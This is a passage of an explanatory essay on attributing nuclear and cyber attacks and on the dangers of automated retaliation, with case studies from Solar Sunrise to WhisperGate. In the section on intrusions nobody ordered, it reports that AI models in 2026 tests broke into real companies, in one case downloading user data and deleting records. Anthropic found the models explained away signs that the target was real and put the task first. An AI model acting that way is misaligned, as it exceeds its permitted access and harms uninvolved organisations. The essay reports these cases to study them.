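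Identifying the culprit would depend on police work, intelligence and nuclear forensics, the study of captured nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to learn where it came from. Nuclear forensics began with the monitoring of weapons tests. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, published in The National Interest, recounts that an American weather aircraft with filters picked up radioactive debris a few days after the first Soviet test in 1949, and that President Harry Truman announced the discovery several weeks later. Scientists only had to show that a bomb had exploded, because nobody doubted whose it was, but after an anonymous attack they would also have to find out who made the bomb.

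### How nuclear forensics works

*Collecting debris.* An explosion near the ground draws soil and rubble into the fireball, where they mix with the bomb's remains and later fall as radioactive particles. Teams have to sample both this fallout and the air. They use computer models of the radioactive cloud to decide where to look, but according to the National Academies' 2021 review, *Assessing U.S. Nuclear Forensics*, these models are least certain soon after the explosion. Soldiers collect ground samples for the United States, and the review recommends that a Department of Energy expert always go with them to choose the spots. If the samples are missing some particle sizes or elements, every later step of the analysis is less reliable.

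*Measuring isotopes.* Isotopes are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it leaves two smaller atoms. The mixture of these fragments depends on the fuel and on the energy of the neutrons that split the atoms, so chemists can use it to tell which fuel the bomb used. Fuel that did not split provides more information, such as how enriched the uranium was.

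Radioactive decay can also show when someone last purified the fuel. Half of any amount of plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. If the purification removed all the americium, the time since then is

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + A/P),

where A/P is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. One americium atom for every two of plutonium gives a little over eight years. An explosion changes both amounts, so after an attack analysts would have to correct for that first.

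*Reconstructing the design.* Weapons laboratories have computer programs that predict what a given weapon design will produce when it explodes. Analysts would try different designs in these programs until the predicted debris matched the samples. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) warns that interpreting the debris of an unknown device is much harder than the laboratories' usual work on American weapons.

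A laboratory can identify the source of nuclear material from its composition only if it has reference samples to compare it with. Other countries hold much of the necessary data, and a state with something to hide has little reason to share its samples. Even an incomplete collection can still rule out suspects.

Similar materials can be hard to tell apart. In an international exercise that Chichester describes, laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organisation examined two batches of uranium pellets made from the same ingredients by different processes. The laboratories could distinguish the batches by their impurities and physical structure, but not by their isotopes. An explosion would destroy the pellets' structure, so investigators would have less evidence than the laboratories had.

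The most detailed public timetable comes from scientific societies and not from a government. It appears in American Physical Society and AAAS's *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report whose working group included retired weapons scientists:

| Question | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less |
| Was the fuel uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
| How old is the material, and how did someone produce it? | A week to months |
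| What was the design? | Weeks to months |

The report warned that delays in collecting or moving samples could lengthen these times, and that early findings would probably need revision. The National Academies found in 2021 that the process had become faster, partly because laboratories had learned to do several tasks at once, but gave no new figures. A US government demonstration of the process in 2015 took 16 organisations 21 days. Even if all these times were cut to a tenth, probably only the first question could be answered within the half hour that a missile attack allows.

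### Why the source of the material does not identify the attacker

A perfect match would show which reactor or enrichment plant had produced the fuel. The fuel may have changed hands since, with or without its owner's knowledge. The United States and the Soviet Union both sent highly enriched uranium to research reactors in other countries, so material matched to an American plant could have come from a foreign university. Smugglers have also had such material. Chichester's examples include uranium that police and border guards seized in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011.

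Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, distinguishes an authorised transfer from a security breach. A government that sold a bomb to terrorists deserves a very different response from one whose guard took a bribe to let them steal it. But the debris could be identical in both cases, so a system that retaliated automatically when debris matched a country's nuclear material would treat them alike.

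A state might also use a bomb and blame terrorists, or claim that its weapon had been stolen. Forensics alone could not disprove either story. The National Academies still expect forensics to be valuable after an attack on the United States or an ally, because it might be needed to prevent retaliation "against the wrong country". It can help only if the government waits for the results before retaliating.

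### The argument that attackers could not stay anonymous

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think this emphasis on debris makes attribution look harder than it is. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), they asked whether a state could give a nuclear bomb to terrorists and escape blame. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they studied non-nuclear ones. According to *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* in The Wilson Quarterly, they used a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008.

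*New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) reports that investigators identified the attackers in 40% of attacks with up to four deaths and 73% of those with more than 100. They did so in 36 of the 37 attacks (97%) that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Lieber and Press attribute this pattern to governments searching much harder after a large attack. A nuclear attack would lead to the largest investigation in history.

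Tracing the group to its sponsor should then be fairly simple. A state would trust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well and that had a record of competence and secrecy, and very few groups would qualify. Most groups with state support have only one or two sponsors. By one count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* adds that investigators usually succeed through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. The US government had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

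Such odds should deter a sponsor, since nuclear retaliation could destroy its regime. Even a 73% chance of exposure would be far too high for a leader who wanted to survive, and one who did not mind retaliation could attack directly and would not need terrorists.

The data support the first step of this argument better than the second, because they show how often investigators named a group but not how often investigators correctly traced a secret sponsor. Terrorists also claim responsibility for many of their attacks, which a group protecting its sponsor would probably avoid doing. The sample is also small, so a success rate of 36 out of 37 is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to nearly 100%.

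Other objections concern bombs that no government handed over to terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought terrorists were more likely to steal material and build a crude bomb. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a common benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms, less than 0.002% of that. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found the argument persuasive but noted that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold weapons technology abroad. A reader asked Press whether a government could blame a rogue part of its own security services. Press replied that no sane leader would risk the regime by relying on an enraged enemy to show mercy.

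Press's reply is convincing about leaders deciding whether to hand over a bomb, but it is less reassuring to a government that has actually lost one. FPRI (2007) had earlier called the prospects for deterrence through nuclear attribution uncertain, and recommended that the United States leave its declared policy ambiguous.

### Traced eventually, or traced before the reply

Lieber and Press may well be right that an attacker could not expect to stay anonymous for long, but an automated system would have to identify the attacker much sooner. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and the UN Security Council passed a resolution the same day condemning ETA by name. Within two days police were arresting suspects with no connection to ETA, and investigators eventually traced the attack to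 Islamist militants. Madrid would presumably count as a successful attribution in a database of attacks, but an automated system that acted on the first day's judgement would have retaliated against the wrong group.

Early suspicion is most likely to mislead during a crisis. Suppose a bomb explodes in the port of a country that is close to war with a rival, and before seeing any evidence the government thinks there is a 98% chance that the rival did it (the numbers here are invented). A witness report that is ten times as likely if somebody else did it would lower that chance to 83%. A debris match that is a thousand times as likely if somebody else did it would lower it to 5% even without the witness report. But a machine set to retaliate at 80% would have fired before the laboratories finished analysing the debris.

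A country loses little by waiting to retaliate after an attack with a smuggled nuclear bomb. The bomb might kill the country's leaders, but it could not destroy submarines at sea or missiles spread over thousands of kilometres. Surviving officials could take weeks to decide, and a sponsor of the attack would still have reason to fear retaliation. Deterring an anonymous attack therefore depends on patient investigation and forces that survive, and automating retaliation adds nothing useful.

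### Provoking a war between two other states

Some attackers might want the victim to retaliate quickly against the wrong country. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, writes that the main fear of this kind during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which never happened.

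How hard it would be to provoke an automated retaliator depends on what triggers the machine:

| What triggers retaliation | What a third party would have to do |
|---|---|
| One sensor | Falsify its data so that missiles seem to come from the rival |
| A display that combines all sensors | Insert a realistic simulated attack after the data have been merged |
| Satellites and radars that the machine reads separately | Falsify both sets of data so that they agree in time and place |
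| Perimeter's three conditions | Wait until leaders have armed the system, then cause a nuclear explosion and cut off the leaders |

In 1979, test software accidentally made a simulated attack appear on NORAD's combined display. Doing this deliberately would require access to a closely guarded network, and falsifying two separate kinds of sensor would be even harder. Johnson thought such an operation was probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expected AI to make it easier.

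To trigger Perimeter, a third party would have needed a real bomb or a very good imitation. It would not have had to plant evidence against the United States, because the targets were already chosen. One bomb in Moscow during a crisis might have caused both the explosion and the loss of contact that Perimeter checked for, though the bunker crew could still have refused to launch.

False reports can also provoke people. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. A machine connected only to satellites and radars would not have received the story, which is an advantage of limiting its inputs. However, a third party that discovered what triggers the machine would know which signals to produce. Secrecy would make that harder, but the machine cannot deter a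 rival who doesn't know about it.

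## Telling a cyberattack from a fault, a theft or an accident

A government that detects a missile or an explosion at least knows that something has happened. The owner of a computer network may not know for months, and may then struggle to work out whether anyone meant harm. Four kinds of event can look alike on a network:

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Hardware or software fails without any outside interference | A faulty update takes an email service offline |
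| Espionage | An intruder copies information and leaves everything working | Someone steals a ministry's personnel files |
| Preparation | An intruder secures access in order to do damage later | Someone plants hidden access in a power company for use in a war |
| Attack | An intruder damages, disables or alters a system | Someone opens an electricity grid's circuit breakers |

Intrusions do not all deserve the same reply, though newspapers often call them all "cyberattacks". Most governments spy, and they rarely treat a rival's spying as an act of war.

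An intrusion can also start as espionage and become an attack. In the spring of 2015 intruders used infected email attachments to get into the office networks of Ukrainian electricity companies. They spent months exploring and stealing passwords, and a defender who had found them that summer would have seen only theft. On 23 December they used those passwords to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

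An attack can also look like a malfunction. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing operators recordings of normal readings. The operators would have seen machines breaking for no obvious reason.

### Why there may be nothing to see

A thief who steals a file takes only a copy, so the original stays where it was. The main evidence of the theft is in logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections and commands. An intruder who controls a computer can often delete or alter its logs.

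A missile warning concerns something that has just happened, but an intruder may have entered a network long before anyone noticed, and the logs from that time may no longer exist. A sudden failure may be the first visible sign of an intrusion that began the previous year, or it may be unrelated to any intrusion.

Even a complete log often leaves an intruder's purpose unclear. A password that lets an intruder read a pump's settings may also let them change those settings. A program that can only erase disks reveals more, because it has no use in espionage. But careful intruders may install such a program only at the last moment, and until then they need the same hidden access as a spy.

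### How programs look for intruders

A program can look for attacks by comparing everything on the network with a list of known signatures. A signature is a distinctive feature of something defenders have already identified as malicious, such as a sequence of bytes in a file or the internet address of a server. This method gives few false alarms, but it misses new code, and intruders can often avoid a match by changing a few bytes. It also misses anyone who logs in with a stolen password and uses only the network's ordinary tools.

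*Unusual behaviour.* Other programs learn what is normal on a network, such as who logs in, when and from where, and report departures from it. This can reveal an intruder whose code nobody has seen before. But a patient intruder can stay within the normal range, and one who was already inside during the learning period will look normal. The method also measures how rare an event is, not how harmful it is, so it can rate an employee logging in on holiday as more unusual than a careful spy.

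A login from a new country, a new administrator account and a large transfer of data may each be innocent. They are much more suspicious if all three involve the same user within an hour. Programs that combine logs from many machines can find such sequences, but they miss anything that no machine recorded, and they can link unrelated events that happened close together.

AI has made it easier to search large logs. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent carried out the whole intrusion and that the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The log held more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The company could establish that the access was unauthorised and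 that the intruder had obtained credentials, but its software could not determine why anyone had wanted them.

### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois mistakenly linked a pump failure at a small water utility near Springfield to a login, recorded in the utility's logs, from an internet address in Russia. The centre reported on 10 November that a Russian intruder had turned the control system on and off until the pump burned out. Someone leaked the report to the press.

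ICS-CERT, the federal team that dealt with cyber incidents in industrial equipment, heard about the report six days after it came out. Its analysts could not confirm an intrusion from a log file, so it sent people to interview staff, inspect the plant and collect more records. According to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, published on 23 November 2011, neither the team nor the FBI found evidence of an intrusion or of malicious traffic from abroad.

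The login came from a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday in Russia, according to Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren’t Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011). Jim Mimlitz, who had helped set up the control system, said he could have settled the matter with "just one phone call". *Hack Against SCADA System*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a later account that the login came months before the failure and that the pump had simply burned out. ICS-CERT was still studying the cause on 23 November, so the evidence that the pump wore out is weaker than the evidence that nobody broke in.

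The long gap between the two events should have made the analysts doubtful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility gets an innocent login from abroad about once every two months, at random times. The chance of finding at least one in the five months before a pump fails is

1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 92%.

The chance of finding a foreign login in the last hour before the failure is about 0.07%. A login in that hour would have been worth investigating urgently, while one from months earlier was almost no evidence of an attack. A program that links logs needs to weigh each login by how soon the failure followed it, or it will find a suspect for nearly every breakdown.

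An automatic responder could reasonably have started a spare pump and blocked remote logins until someone had called the contractor. If it had retaliated against the Russian address, it would have damaged whatever network the contractor had used on holiday, in response to a pump failure. Waiting did almost no harm, because the failure never affected the utility's customers.

### A week of outages

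Fifteen years later, a series of failures looked much more like a coordinated attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, describe the outages and the causes that the organisations gave:

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft, whose email and office services failed worldwide | A server upgrade failed because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
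| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance on a network for classified communications |

The air traffic failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A program that linked events by time could easily have classified the outages as a series of enemy attacks on the country's communications, transport, banks and intelligence services. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or deliberate.

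Finding no evidence of an attack does not prove that there was none, and companies have a motive not to admit a breach. But most of these organisations named a specific change to their own systems, which their engineers could check, and that is better evidence of a fault than a failure to find an intruder. Microsoft's defect had been in place since the summer, so a fault, like an intrusion, can go unnoticed for months.

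Some of the outages may still have shared a cause. AI tools have been finding many software flaws, and organisations are hurrying to repair them before hackers can use them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs made after an alert about PHP, a language that runs many websites. Some systems did not restart properly afterwards. Defensive work had caused the kind of outage an enemy might have wanted, and an automated responder that did not account for maintenance schedules could have misclassified it as sabotage.

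The same article reports a real intrusion into an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. According to an anonymous source, the CIA had already dealt with it, but it was unclear who was responsible or what they had obtained. Most people noticed the outages immediately but learned of the intrusion only from the press, so the amount of disruption was a poor guide to whether anyone had broken in.

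During the outages, an automatic responder should have switched to backup systems, restored the last working version of the software where it could, and saved the logs. To retaliate, it would have had to choose an enemy without having found an intruder.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A cyber intrusion can happen without any person ordering it, though investigators usually assume that somebody chose to break in. In 2026 the Claude AI models broke into several companies while their developer, Anthropic, was testing how well they could hack into simulated networks. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, where the models searched for their fictional targets.

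Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such cases, which the company found in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest was from April. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup, because its instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, and concluded that the models had also explained away signs that their surroundings were real and had recklessly put the task first. One model carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, while another stopped once it realised this.

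These cases do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of event. In one, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which looks like espionage followed by an attack, but for the people running the test it was an accident. The Hugging Face intrusion was similar. Hugging Face made it public five days before OpenAI, another AI developer, announced on 21 July that its own models had been responsible. During those five days, a reader of Hugging Face's disclosure could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

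The victims needed to cut off the intruder, change the stolen passwords and keep the records, whatever the intruder's purpose. A machine can take those steps as soon as it has good evidence that somebody lacks permission to be there. Punishing an intruder requires judging intent, and in these cases the evidence of intent was in the developers' test records, which the victims could not see. An automatic strike against the source would also have punished people who were willing to admit the mistake and help repair the damage.

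### Intruders in nuclear command networks

The same uncertainty is most dangerous in nuclear command and control, the people and equipment a state uses to order or withhold a nuclear strike. Suppose technicians find unknown code on a computer that relays launch orders. A rival may have put it there to learn whether the country is preparing to fire, which could even reassure the rival in a crisis. Or the rival may intend to block the launch order at the start of a war. Code that opens a hidden connection and waits for instructions would work for either purpose.

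A government that finds such code may fear a first strike, since an attacker would want to disable its missiles just before destroying them. Its leaders might then feel pressure to fire while they still could. Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned early in the computer age that commanders could come to fear the vulnerability of their command systems so much that they would seriously consider striking first.

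Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command or information hubs can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. If every order passes through one hub, an enemy that disables it may be able to disarm the country for a time. She also argues that unintended nuclear use is more likely when systems are complex and entangled, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share equipment such as a communications satellite. An intruder who wanted only to disrupt a conventional campaign could then seem to be attacking the nuclear forces.

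The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, warns that cyber operations against these networks give states reasons to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A state that has found a way to block its rival's missiles cannot reveal it, because the rival would fix the weakness. The rival therefore still trusts its deterrent, while the intruder knows it can block the missiles, so each side expects the other to back down.

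An overcautious security program could also cause the loss of contact with leaders that is one of the three conditions for launch in a system like Perimeter. Disconnecting a suspect computer at once is usually sensible on an office network, but on a nuclear network that computer might carry the link between the leaders and the launch system. It would be safer for the program to alert people, compare the link with a backup, and disconnect the computer only when another route was working.

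### What players did with a weakness in the enemy's network

No public record shows how leaders behave when they find such an intruder, so researchers have used war games. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one with 580 players in 115 teams, in eleven settings including universities, military colleges and an online version. About 71% of the players were American, and roughly one in six had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional state facing a neighbour with equal forces, including nuclear weapons.

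The teams made plans for two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The organisers randomly assigned each team one of four conditions: a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command network that the team could exploit, a weakness in its own network that the enemy could exploit, both, or neither. Exploiting a weakness would probably succeed and would stop the other side from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

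| Where the weakness was | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Planned to exploit a weakness, second crisis | Planned to use nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy's network only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both networks | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Own network only, or neither | 28% | Just over 30%, although the game had given them no such weakness | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9% of teams did in the second. The results go against the fear that a vulnerable state will rush to use them. None of the teams with only a weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained. Some players doubted their missiles would work.

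The main danger came from players' confidence in their own cyber weapon. They trusted it more than they feared the enemy's, although the instructions described the two in nearly identical words. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty of them discussed exploiting the cyber weakness, another 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned to do it without a cyberattack.

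The nuclear percentages come from small numbers of teams. If the groups were about equal, 21% would be roughly six teams and 11% about three. A difference of six teams to none is unlikely to be chance, but six to three easily could be. The game's weapon was also unusually powerful by design, and teams made plans without facing a live opponent or playing out the consequences.

A more important limit is that the game told vulnerable teams what the enemy could do to their network, so they did not have to decide whether code in a launch computer was there for espionage or sabotage. The restraint that Schneider and her colleagues observed may therefore not carry over to a government that discovers an intruder and has to guess the intruder's purpose.

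To protect themselves, many teams planned to predelegate launch authority or wanted to automate the launch. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another planned to have lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the enemy so.

Such a plan makes it harder for an enemy to block retaliation, which gives it some value as a deterrent. But it also makes a judgement about computer faults part of the decision to start a nuclear war. A failed repair like the one at the NSA could look to a commander like the start of an enemy attack. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading the network over more nodes and adding more routes between them. An attacker would then be less confident of success, and commanders would not need authority to launch by themselves.

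### Nuclear replies to cyberattacks in US policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples include attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but its wording does not exclude them.

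The next administration was vaguer about which non-nuclear attacks might draw a nuclear response. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* kept nuclear weapons as a deterrent to "a narrow range" of other strategic attacks and promised a very high bar for using them, but it dropped the list of examples. Officials deliberately left such attacks undefined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*. The review also promised to keep a human "in the loop", which rules out an automatic nuclear reply to a cyberattack. US Strategic Command repeated that promise in 2025.

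The second Trump administration has not replaced this policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed in August that the declaratory policy would not change. A separate review of nuclear strategy was still under way, and its likely recommendations included more limited nuclear options.

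Both posture reviews refer to attacks, but neither explains whether hidden access to a command network would count as one before anyone used it. That vagueness may discourage some intruders. But if American technicians found dormant code in a warning computer during a crisis, the president would have to decide whether it was espionage or the start of an attack, and an adversary would have no published rule for predicting that decision.

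## Identifying who made a cyberattack

Once investigators decide that an intrusion was an attack, a government that wants to retaliate has to identify the machine that sent the traffic, the people who operated it, and the government or group they worked for.

Software is better at identifying the machine an attack came from than the people who operated it or whoever sponsored them. Data crosses the internet in packets that carry a return address, and in a two-way connection that address normally has to be genuine for the replies to arrive. A program can read the address in milliseconds. But the intruder may have taken over an innocent person's computer, and finding the machine that controlled it usually requires logs from the computer's owner, who is often in another country. Investigators have to connect the last machine they trace to a person to identify the operators. Identifying the sponsor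 takes evidence of orders, pay or employment, which rarely passes through the victim's network. *Honing Cyber Attribution* adds that governments can hide their involvement by delegating attacks to people outside the state.

A defender can block an attack knowing only which machine sent it, but a government that wants to punish whoever ordered the attack needs to know who that was. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who revealed MonsterMind, described how an automatic counterattack could hit the wrong target. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, he imagined someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

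### Degrees of certainty

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The work has three layers. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in, operational analysts work out what kind of operation it was, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, since a log can record how an intruder got in but not the motive. Officials should therefore state their conclusions as probabilities, and each government has to decide how much certainty it needs before it acts.

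Rid and Buchanan also conclude that no technical routine can fully automate attribution. They wrote before today's AI, but part of their reasoning still holds. The quality of an attribution depends on how many kinds of source investigators can use, and many of the best sources are outside the victim's network. In 1998, in a case called Moonlight Maze, spies were stealing files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted signals and human sources, and checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. With this evidence, they could blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

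Investigators can sometimes connect an intrusion to an organisation because one person was careless. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike noticed the nickname "cpyy" in a series of intrusions and traced it through registration records to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and buildings. The researcher used these to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they report that other leading security companies are more sceptical of research into online identities.

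### What it costs to fake the evidence

An attacker who wants someone else to take the blame can plant evidence, which investigators call a false flag. How much a clue is worth therefore depends on how hard it would be to fake:

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The last machine in the chain | Very low: rent or break into a computer abroad |
| Language in the code | The programmers' country | Low: change a setting and borrow some slang |
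| Working hours | The operators' time zone | Low, though someone has to keep to the schedule |
| Code | Shared authors or suppliers | Low if the code is public, high if it has never leaked |
| Servers and domain names | Links to earlier operations | High: take over another group's servers |
| Choice of targets | Who benefits | High, unless the real attacker wants the same targets |
| Intercepted communications | Who gave the order | Very high: stage conversations on a line the victim is tapping |
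| Human sources | Who gave the order | Very high: run a double agent |

Investigators use even clues that are easy to fake, because many attackers don't bother to fake them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. According to the indictment, the group's malicious software contacted its servers during Shanghai business hours, with breaks at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends.

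Similarities in code can mislead investigators about who made an attack. Cisco Talos, the security research team of the network company Cisco, points out that two unconnected groups may take code from the same source, and that one may copy another's features to deceive analysts. Shared code is much stronger evidence of a common author if it has never circulated. Duqu, a spying program, shared important modules with Stuxnet that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both.

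A sophisticated attack narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed Iranian-type centrifuges to test it on, which very few governments, and no weak group, could have obtained. Crude tools don't narrow the list, because a strong government can easily use them to pretend to be a weak group.

### From first suspicion to finding

In February 1998, intruders got into at least 11 US military computer systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Gulf for possible action against Iraq. Some of the traffic in the case, which became known as Solar Sunrise, passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the deputy defense secretary told President Clinton early on that these might be the first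 shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

The Air Force had alerted the FBI on 3 February. On 25 February agents searched the homes of two California teenagers, who confessed and gave information about an older Israeli teenager, according to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive. Part of the evidence for the search came from a court-ordered wiretap. The attack's route, timing and military targets had all suggested Iraq, and a program that weighed those clues would probably have blamed Iraq.

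In the Sony Pictures case, the first suspicion, that North Korea was responsible, was right. On 24 November 2014 hackers disabled the studio's computers, and they later published its internal emails. The studio was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. According to *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025), analysts had matched the malware, domain names and internet addresses with those of earlier North Korean campaigns. Some independent researchers objected that such clues are easy to copy, and thought a former employee was a more likely culprit. In January 2015 the New York Times reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain why officials were more confident than their published evidence seemed to justify. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean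 programmer over the attack.

The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was designed to mislead. On 9 February, a program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers just before the opening ceremony. Within days, research teams had found features they associated with China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, did not name a culprit and suggested a false flag.

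The most persuasive clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's software writes into a program to list the tools that built it. Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that the header in the file-erasing part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the header listed programming tools from the late 1990s, while the program contained start-up code from a 2010 version of the tools and referred to a Windows component that did not exist in the 1990s. Someone had copied the header from the North Korean malware. The attackers made another version less than two hours after the attack and, apparently in their hurry, forgot to fake its header.

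Kaspersky's analysts had found the match on 13 February but held back because it "seemed too good to be true", and they published the explanation in March. A program that only looked for matching headers would have assigned its highest confidence to the clue that the attackers had planted. Software could check a header against the rest of a file almost instantly, but someone would first have to think of adding that check.

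Some invented numbers show how much forgery matters. Suppose that, before anyone examines the header, there is a 30% chance that Lazarus is guilty, a 5% chance that another group is guilty and trying to frame Lazarus, and a 65% chance that another group is guilty and not framing anyone. Lazarus or a forger would leave a matching header nine times in ten, and anyone else would leave one once in 10,000 times. After finding a match, a program that ignored forgery would rate Lazarus 99.97% likely to be guilty. Allowing for forgery lowers that to 86%. A more exact match would not raise the 86%, because a good forger could produce one too.

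Turla, a group that Western officials link to Russian intelligence, used another country's hacking operation. In November 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described two spying tools that Turla was using. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) concluded that the tools were "very likely Iranian in origin", and that the Iranians almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' systems, copied their files and used their servers to send its own malware to victims. Reuters' *Hacking the Hackers* (2019) reports that Turla used Iranian tools and servers to break into organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months. A victim who correctly traced the commands to an Iranian group's server would still have been wrong to blame that group, because Turla was sending them.

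On 13 January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers posing as Poles defaced Ukrainian government websites. They also used WhisperGate, a program that destroys data. Investigators came to agree that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. Several first suspected its well-known hacking unit, Sandworm, but in September 2024 the United States unsealed charges against officers of another GRU unit, Unit 29155, which is better known for assassination and sabotage.

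| Case | First suspicion | Later finding | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Three teenagers | 22 days from the alert to the confessions |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | North Korea | North Korea | 25 days to the official accusation |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, China or Russia | Sandworm, a GRU unit | 2 years 8 months to criminal charges |
| Turla's tools, 2017 | Turla's own tools | Tools that Turla took from Iranian hackers | 23 months between the British reports |
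| WhisperGate, 2022 | Sandworm | Unit 29155 of the GRU | 2 years 8 months to criminal charges |

Governments may know who made an attack long before they say so publicly. The Washington Post reported 15 days after the Olympic attack that American intelligence already blamed the GRU. The early mistake about which unit carried out WhisperGate would not have mattered much to a government deciding which country to hold responsible. Even so, the quickest of these findings took weeks.

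### Secret intelligence

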